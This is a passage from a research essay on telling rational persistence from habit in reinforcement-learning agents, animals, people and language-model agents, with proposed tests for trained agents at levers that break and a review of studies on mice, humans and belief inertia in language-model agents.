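
The objection is much weaker for trained agents, because the training program specifies both the distribution of levers and the reward. The researcher can't adjust either after seeing how long the agent persists. A patient agent should stop after 14 failures if *h* was 0.01 in training, and after six if it was 0.1. An agent that keeps trying until it has failed 200 times in both cases isn't optimal for its training. A dogmatic prior that would make 200 optimal is irrelevant, because the agent never trained on the punishing worlds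 it describes.

This reply settles only what behaviour the training favours, not what the agent believes or wants. As Armstrong and Mindermann would point out, a network may match the optimal policy for many different internal reasons. The evidence from Hennig and Kuo suggests that something like a belief is often one of those reasons, but the match is partial and the tasks are small.

### Agents trained on levers that never break

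The reply works because training determines the prior. But if no lever ever breaks in training, that prior has *h* = 0, and an agent can be optimal for its training and still perform very badly when a lever breaks.

If all the training levers pay half the time, the agent should never stop pressing. More realistically, suppose each training lever has its own fixed payout rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can then learn that a lever is bad, but it will mistake a break for a very long run of bad luck. The table shows how many failures in a row should make a short-sighted agent stop if its pressing cost is 0.1.

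| Levers in training | Agent's record at this lever before the break | Stops after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay half the time, break once in 100 presses | Any, ending with a pellet | 8 failures |
| Pay at different fixed rates, never break | 5 pellets from 10 presses | 48 failures |
| Pay at different fixed rates, never break | 50 pellets from 100 presses | 408 failures |
| Pay at different fixed rates, never break | 500 pellets from 1,000 presses | 4,008 failures |
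| Pay half the time, never break | Any | Never |

In the middle rows, the agent persists longer the more it has pressed, as theories of habit also predict. Here this pattern follows from correct inference with a prior that leaves out the possibility of a break. An agent that looked ahead would persist at least as long.

A real network may not follow the table. If presses in training succeed half the time and the levers never break, 100 million presses have only about a 5% chance of containing a run of 30 failures, so training has practically no influence on what the network does after such a run. Ortega and colleagues make this point about any input that never occurs in training, and add that it applies especially to histories longer than the training episodes. The network may keep pressing for ever or happen to quit, but neither would be good evidence of a belief about breaks.

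Adding very rare breaks to training hardly helps, although in theory it should make an enormous difference. With a hazard rate of one in a million, a perfectly patient Bayes-optimal agent would quit after 40 failures instead of never quitting. But if a training episode lasts 100 presses, only about one episode in 10,000 contains a break. In that episode, an agent that never quits wastes about 50 presses, which reduces its reward by 5. Quitting at the right time could therefore raise its average reward per episode by at most 0.0005, compared with a total of about 40. An ordinary training run is unlikely to pick up a difference that small.

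The obvious remedy is to train the agent on levers that break often and at many different rates, so that it learns to work out the rate, as Wang's network did. But this training covers only the kinds of change the designer thought of. Alver and Precup cite a simulated ant-like robot that learned to adapt to different tasks that all involved walking forwards, but could not walk backwards when a new task required it. Similarly, an agent that has learned to recognise levers that fail suddenly may not recognise that a feeder is slowly wearing out.

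## Tests that separate rational persistence from its look-alikes

The number of failed presses before an agent stops isn't enough to determine why it persisted. With the usual payoffs, a forward-looking Bayesian agent stops after 6, 14 or 20 failures when the hazard rate is 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. An agent that keeps only a running average of its rewards typically stops after the same numbers of failures when its learning rate is 0.24, 0.11 or 0.08. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change something that would affect only one of them.

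### What each explanation predicts

The tables show how seven changes affect pressing after a break. The belief-based agent wants food and knows how its levers behave. When rewards become rarer, they also become bigger, so the average stays the same.

| Change | Belief about the lever | Habit from repetition | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower hazard rate in training | Persists longer, because a break is a less likely cause of each failure | No effect after equal practice, because only past presses matter | Persists longer if training has lowered the learning rate to suit |
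| Rarer but bigger rewards | Persists longer, because a working lever also fails often | No effect, because failed presses strengthen the habit as much as rewarded ones | Little effect, because the average reward is the same |
| More practice at the lever | No effect, because each pellet restarts the count of failures | Persists longer, because every press strengthens the habit | Little effect once the average has settled |
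| Unmistakable signal of the break | Stops at once, because no later press can pay | Continues, because the signal doesn't undo past presses | Continues, because only results change the average |
| Worthless outcome | Stops, because food no longer repays the effort | Continues, because the habit holds no record of the outcome | Continues until the agent receives the worthless outcome |
| Higher price per press | Stops slightly sooner, because one pellet would still reveal a valuable lever | No direct effect, because the habit ignores effort | Stops much sooner, because the average has less far to fall |
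| Reading or altering the belief | The belief falls with each failure, and setting it to "broken" stops the pressing | Pressing continues whatever the belief, because the habit doesn't use it | Pressing continues unless the researcher alters the average itself |

| Change | Saving on complexity | Liking the action | Taking one's own actions as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower hazard rate in training | Persists longer, because pressing is right more often overall | No effect, because pressing is as pleasant as before | Little effect if each failure raises its confidence anyway |
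| Rarer but bigger rewards | No effect once it knows that the lever is broken | No effect, because food isn't the reason | Persists longer, because failures count less against the lever |
| More practice at the lever | Persists longer if pressing becomes a larger share of all its actions | No effect, unless the liking grows with practice | No effect, because the last pellet already made it certain |
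| Unmistakable signal of the break | May continue, because it already knew | Continues, because food isn't the reason | Stops, because it no longer has to infer the state |
| Worthless outcome | Presses less but may not stop, because its usual action is still the easiest | Continues, because it wants to press | Continues if it only imitates an expert who wanted the food |
| Higher price per press | Presses much less, because the loss outweighs the saving | Stops if the price exceeds the pleasure | No effect if it only imitates the expert |
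| Reading or altering the belief | The belief is already "broken", so setting it there changes nothing | No effect, because the belief isn't the reason | The belief rises with failures, and setting it to "broken" stops the pressing |

No single test is enough, partly because an agent's persistence can combine inference and habit. The agent might infer from the evidence that its lever works, then press out of habit whenever it infers this. It would respond correctly to hazard rates and signals but keep pressing for worthless food. Rational persistence therefore requires responding sensibly to both the evidence and the value of the outcome.

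Finding a belief that explains an agent's persistence doesn't show that the persistence is rational, because the evidence may not justify the belief. An agent could be convinced after 500 failures that its lever works, even though the evidence doesn't support this, and stop pressing as soon as a researcher altered that conviction.

### Three hazard rates with equal practice

Suppose a researcher trains three groups of recurrent agents on levers with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Every lever starts out working and delivers a pellet on half of presses. Each press subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, and later pellets count as much as earlier ones. When an agent quits, a new episode starts with a new lever. After training, the researcher fixes the weights, lets each agent press a working lever for a while, and then breaks the lever without warning. If the agents track the right belief,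 those trained at the lowest hazard rate should persist longest.

Habit could produce the same order of persistence. If a lever's chance of breaking on each press, *h*, is 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, it works for an average of 9, 99 or 999 presses before it breaks. If each press closes 1% of the gap between habit strength and its maximum, habit strength after that many presses is 0.09, 0.63 or 1.00. The agents with the most reliable levers would therefore have both the best reason to persist and the strongest habit.

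To prevent this, the researcher can give every agent the same 40 results before the break. Twenty are pellets, including the last one, and no more than three failures come in a row. Habit strength at this lever is then 0.33 in all three groups. A lever that lasts this long is rare but not new to the *h* = 0.1 agents, since about 1.5% of levers at that hazard rate last for 40 presses. The researcher then repeats the test with only ten results before the break. Habit strength is now only 0.10, so a habitual agent should stop sooner, but a belief-based agent should stop after the same number of failures as before.

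Training might also leave the agent with a general tendency to press, stored in its weights, so the researcher should equalise the total number of training presses across groups. An optimal agent makes about 14 presses per lever at *h* = 0.1 and about 1,018 at *h* = 0.001, so the *h* = 0.1 group needs about 75 times as many levers. It would also help to test copies of the agent saved at different stages of training. More training should bring a belief-based agent closer to the optimal number of presses, whereas a habit would keep increasing the number beyond it.

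Equal practice doesn't rule out the running average, because training can tune its learning rate to the hazard rate. A run of good luck just before the lever breaks would help distinguish a running average from a belief about whether the lever works. One pellet proves that the lever works, and five in a row prove no more than that, but each pellet raises the average. Vertechi's team used the same logic when they checked whether mice ignored the number of earlier rewards. Raising the penalty for each press also helps, if the agent can see the penalty and has trained with several different ones. The table assumes that the averaging agent's stored value is 0.5 before any lucky run, and that the agent stops when this value falls to the penalty for a press.

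| Failures before stopping | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.01 | *h* = 0.001 | *h* = 0.01, after five pellets in a row | *h* = 0.01, price raised to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 6 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Running average, rate tuned to *h* | 6 | 14 | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| Running average, rate always 0.11 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 8 |

Real networks will deviate from these numbers, and some deviations barely reduce their earnings. An agent gets at least 97% of the maximum by stopping anywhere from 5 to 8 failures at *h* = 0.1, from 11 to 26 at *h* = 0.01, and from 14 to about 140 at *h* = 0.001. The last two ranges overlap, so the safest comparison is between *h* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.01. An agent trained at *h* = 0.001 that presses 100 times isn't necessarily showing habit, because stopping sooner would barely have increased its earnings in training. To show habit, the researcher would need to find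 that the number of presses grows with practice.

### Agents that have never met a break

This design doesn't work for an agent whose levers never broke in training. If it has learned that working levers keep working, it should press a dead one forever, and an agent with a strong enough habit would do the same. Counting failures can't distinguish the two, and retraining the agent with levers that break would replace the prior that the researcher wanted to study. The researcher can instead use a test that doesn't require the agent to infer the break from failures, such as outcome devaluation or a signal that the lever has broken.

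Suppose a red lamp comes on when the feeder is disconnected. If the lamp never appeared in the network's training, its effect depends on whatever weights happen to connect that input to the rest of the network. The agent might ignore the lamp because it never learned what the lamp means, or it might stop for no good reason.

The researcher could teach the agent what the lamp means by including some levers that are dead from the start and have the lamp on. But the agent would learn only that some levers are dead, not that a working lever can break. When the lamp comes on above a lever that has just worked, either the lamp is faulty or the lever has broken. If the agent's prior gives zero probability to a working lever breaking, it should conclude that the lamp is faulty and keep pressing, even if it thought the chance of a faulty lamp was one in a million. If the prior rules out faulty lamps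 too, both explanations have zero probability and Bayes' rule gives no answer. An agent can therefore fail the signal test without acting from habit.

Devaluation is more useful here because an agent can understand that food has become worthless without believing that levers can break. The researcher could display the value of a pellet, vary it during training, and then set it to zero. Some of the training changes need to happen partway through an episode, or the agent may learn that the value can't change within one. If the agent stops pressing when the value reaches zero, it was pressing for the food, though it might still never notice a broken lever.

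### What an agent has to know before it can adapt

The same issue comes up in defining an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets it 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, choosing left becomes better, and a mouse that is aware of the move will switch.

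The definition depends on that awareness. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could become aware of the change through repeated trials, with the researcher measuring its choices after learning has settled. They distinguish this from a change in a single trial, which gives the mouse no chance to adapt. A rat on its eighth failure at a dead lever falls between these two cases, and its pressing doesn't rule out that it is an agent. But the definition doesn't specify how many failures a researcher should wait for, and no number would be enough for a rat whose prior rules out breaks.

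Kenton and colleagues add that most trained reinforcement-learning policies aren't agents by their definition, because a frozen policy can't adapt. They count the policy and its training process together as an agent. A meta-learned agent is a less obvious case because its weights are frozen but its memory can change. It would adapt to a newly broken lever only if it had been trained on levers that break, so the same network design might or might not meet the definition, depending on its training.

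Their method also suggests a test for whether an agent likes something for its own sake. The researcher removes everything it leads to, makes sure the agent has learned this, and checks whether the agent still changes its behavior to get it. Suppose a lever clicks before it delivers food. The researcher could disconnect the clicks from the food, give the agent time to learn this, and then move the clicks to another lever. If the agent switches levers to follow the clicks, it likes them for their own sake.

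Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents and goals, but only by assuming that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way. That assumption excludes habit, so we can't use the proof to tell a habitual agent from a rational one.

### Practice and belief in people

The main evidence on how practice affects people comes from *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In the first of its three experiments, 50 people trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one on-screen shape and six with another. Each shape had its own key. During training, pressing the key earned a reward 60% of the time, and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned a reward 60% of the time, but not pressing earned one 90% of the time.

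People had pressed in about 90% of the seconds during training. The averages for the test were as follows:

| Experiment | People | Pressing after less practice | Pressing after more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 36% | 38% |
| 2 | 57 | 63% | 62% |
| 3 | 147 | 38% | 40% |

Practice made almost no difference, which counts against the theory that repetition alone determines persistence. The difference between experiments is more interesting, because people in experiments 1 and 3 had already met this kind of reversal on the first day, with a third shape, and people in experiment 2 had not. We would expect those who have seen one reversal to consider another more likely and to change their behaviour sooner. But they might just have learned to pause now and then. Different people took part in each experiment, and the researchers didn't design them to test this, so the comparison is only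 suggestive.

People who kept pressing also tended to rate the key as still effective. The researchers conclude that these people weren't acting from habit, since they thought that pressing worked. That seems right for many of them, but pressing from habit could also have preserved the belief. Someone who pressed in every second would have received rewards 60% of the time, exactly as in training, and would never have found out about the 90%, so they would have had no reason to stop believing in the key. Ratings made after the block can't distinguish such a person from someone who pressed because they believed the key worked.

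The researchers also doubt that their test could have detected a habit. It only required people to refrain from pressing, which is easy to do deliberately. In other studies, habits appeared when people had to respond within about half a second and disappeared when they had longer. So three days of practice may have produced habits that people could easily override.

They also object to the usual reading of the experiment by Vaghi and colleagues, because the extra pressing by patients with OCD came mainly in blocks where a press still raised the chance of reward slightly. Pressing was free, so constant pressing was the best way to earn money in those blocks.

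### When different models fit the same choices

Researchers who study animals often fit several mathematical models to the same choices to see which fits best, but this frequently fails to identify a single best model. In 2022, Beron and colleagues described mouse choices between two ports with a simple regression that weights recent results most heavily. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, explain that this regression is mathematically equivalent to a stored-value model with forgetting and, under restricted conditions, is also related to a model with hidden states. Beron's team also found that a purely Bayesian model predicted too many switches, because mice tend to repeat their last choice.

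Qü and colleagues compared eight models of how five mice chose between two ports. One port gave a reward 75% of the time and the other never did, and the ports swapped after the mouse had received between 7 and 23 rewards. The simplest stored-value model fit the choices poorly. Bayesian models did much better, but so did stored-value models with additions such as forgetting or a learning rate that adjusts to surprise, so the choices alone couldn't show which kind was right. Dopamine release fit the Bayesian models better. It depended on rewards at both ports, as expected if the mouse tracks a single hidden fact about which port is good. The sample was small, but the result shows how a measurement inside the animal can help separate models when its choices are not enough.

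An agent may not need a probability to behave this way. In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) reproduced mouse choices in a similar task with a machine that has only four internal states. Two stand for confidence in the left or right port, and two intermediate ones become active when rewards stop. They point out that different internal machines can produce exactly the same behaviour, as with any model fitted to behaviour alone.

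The choices may also come from more than one strategy. *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* reports that the performance of 20 of 21 mice varied more than a single strategy would predict, although one port always gave a reward and the other never did. A model fitted to all of a mouse's choices could therefore average several strategies.

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) measured an internal signal and also altered it. Their mice chose left or right, and each choice led to its usual port, upper or lower, 80% of the time and to the other port 20% of the time. In most periods, one port gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better port changed without warning.

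Two strategies fitted the choices of 18 mice equally well. A mouse might plan with a separate value for each port, or infer a single hidden state that determines which port is better. A reward at the upper port should lower what the mouse expects from the lower one only if the mouse uses the second strategy. Dopamine activity matched this prediction, as the response was weaker when a mouse reached one port after being rewarded at the other on the previous trial.

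Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate dopamine neurons in other mice as the mice learned whether they had won. If rewards affected the next choice by changing stored values through dopamine, activating these neurons should have worked like an extra reward, but it had no detectable effect on that choice. Suppressing them had no effect either. The method worked, because activating the neurons just after a mouse had chosen left or right made it more likely to repeat the choice.

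Two connected networks could reproduce these results. A recurrent network learned to predict what would happen next, and a second network learned from rewards which actions to take. With all the weights fixed, the recurrent network's activity tracked the hidden state, and the choices followed it. These networks are similar to the agents in the design with three hazard rates, except that here one of the ports was always worth visiting. The experiment supports the view that mice infer hidden states, but it doesn't test how long a mouse should keep trying when no port gives a reward.

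It also doesn't show that the mice were goal-directed. The inference strategy that fitted their choices used a fixed, habit-like rule to choose an action for each inferred state. Only a devaluation test could show whether a mouse following such a rule was still acting for the water.

### Language-model agents that ignore what they see

Researchers can ask an agent built on a language model about its beliefs while it works. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* with agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent might see a knife on a table and then keep searching for a knife. Wang and colleagues call the cause belief inertia, meaning that the agent sticks to its expectations despite what it has observed.

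They collected 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three points in each. They measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" and subtracted any preference it showed without the history. Before its last action, the model had no strong preference on average. After the action but before the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer. The result weakened that preference slightly but didn't reverse it.

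When Wang, Leong and colleagues added a description of the true situation to the text, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. They conclude that the wrong beliefs had caused the failures. That is plausible, but the agents could also have used the added information directly, independently of the measured belief. A cleaner test would alter the belief inside the network and leave the text unchanged.

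An agent with belief inertia keeps acting on a wrong belief after seeing the answer, whereas a rational agent at a dead lever has only ambiguous evidence. The two would be easy to confuse, because both act sensibly on their beliefs and improve when those beliefs are corrected. Agents did better when they wrote down what they expected, compared it with what they saw, and then updated their beliefs. With one small model, this raised success on unfamiliar household tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%.

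Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a test for agents that keep working for an outcome they should no longer want. Such an agent may have a goal-directed deficit (a poor record of which action earns which outcome) or excess habit (too strong a link from a cue to a response). Schulz and Scheuber would train some identical copies of an agent briefly and others at length, make an outcome worthless, and test the copies without feedback.

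| | Goal-directed deficit | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | Keeps responding after either brief or long training | Keeps responding only after long training |
| Knowledge of which action earns what | Poor | Intact |
| Silencing the link from cue to response | Doesn't help | Restores sensitivity to the outcome's value |

Silencing matters most for language models because their training text includes descriptions of habits, so a model might act out the expected pattern without having a habit. No one can predict from such descriptions what a particular network will do after part of it is disabled.

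Schulz and Scheuber report no results for this proposal, and they acknowledge that silencing works only if the researcher can separate the habitual part of the agent from the goal-directed part. An ordinary recurrent network may have no such division. The agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues would be a good candidate, because it has a separate default network. The test also covers only devaluation, so it can't show whether an agent that correctly values its outcome gives up on a broken lever at the right time.

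Other evaluations leave out hidden states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, let a language model see the whole of a small maze as it moved towards a goal. They did this because it made the best route easy to calculate and removed complications such as memory and exploration. Language-model agents that could see only part of the maze had also done poorly and often retraced their steps, and it was hard to tell whether they lacked ability or weren't pursuing the goal.

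A test where the agent can see the whole environment can detect actions that uncertainty doesn't excuse, but it can't measure rational persistence, which depends on what the agent can't see. In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door for it to open. The agent could see the whole maze, so it had no reason to suspect a hidden door. It still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.
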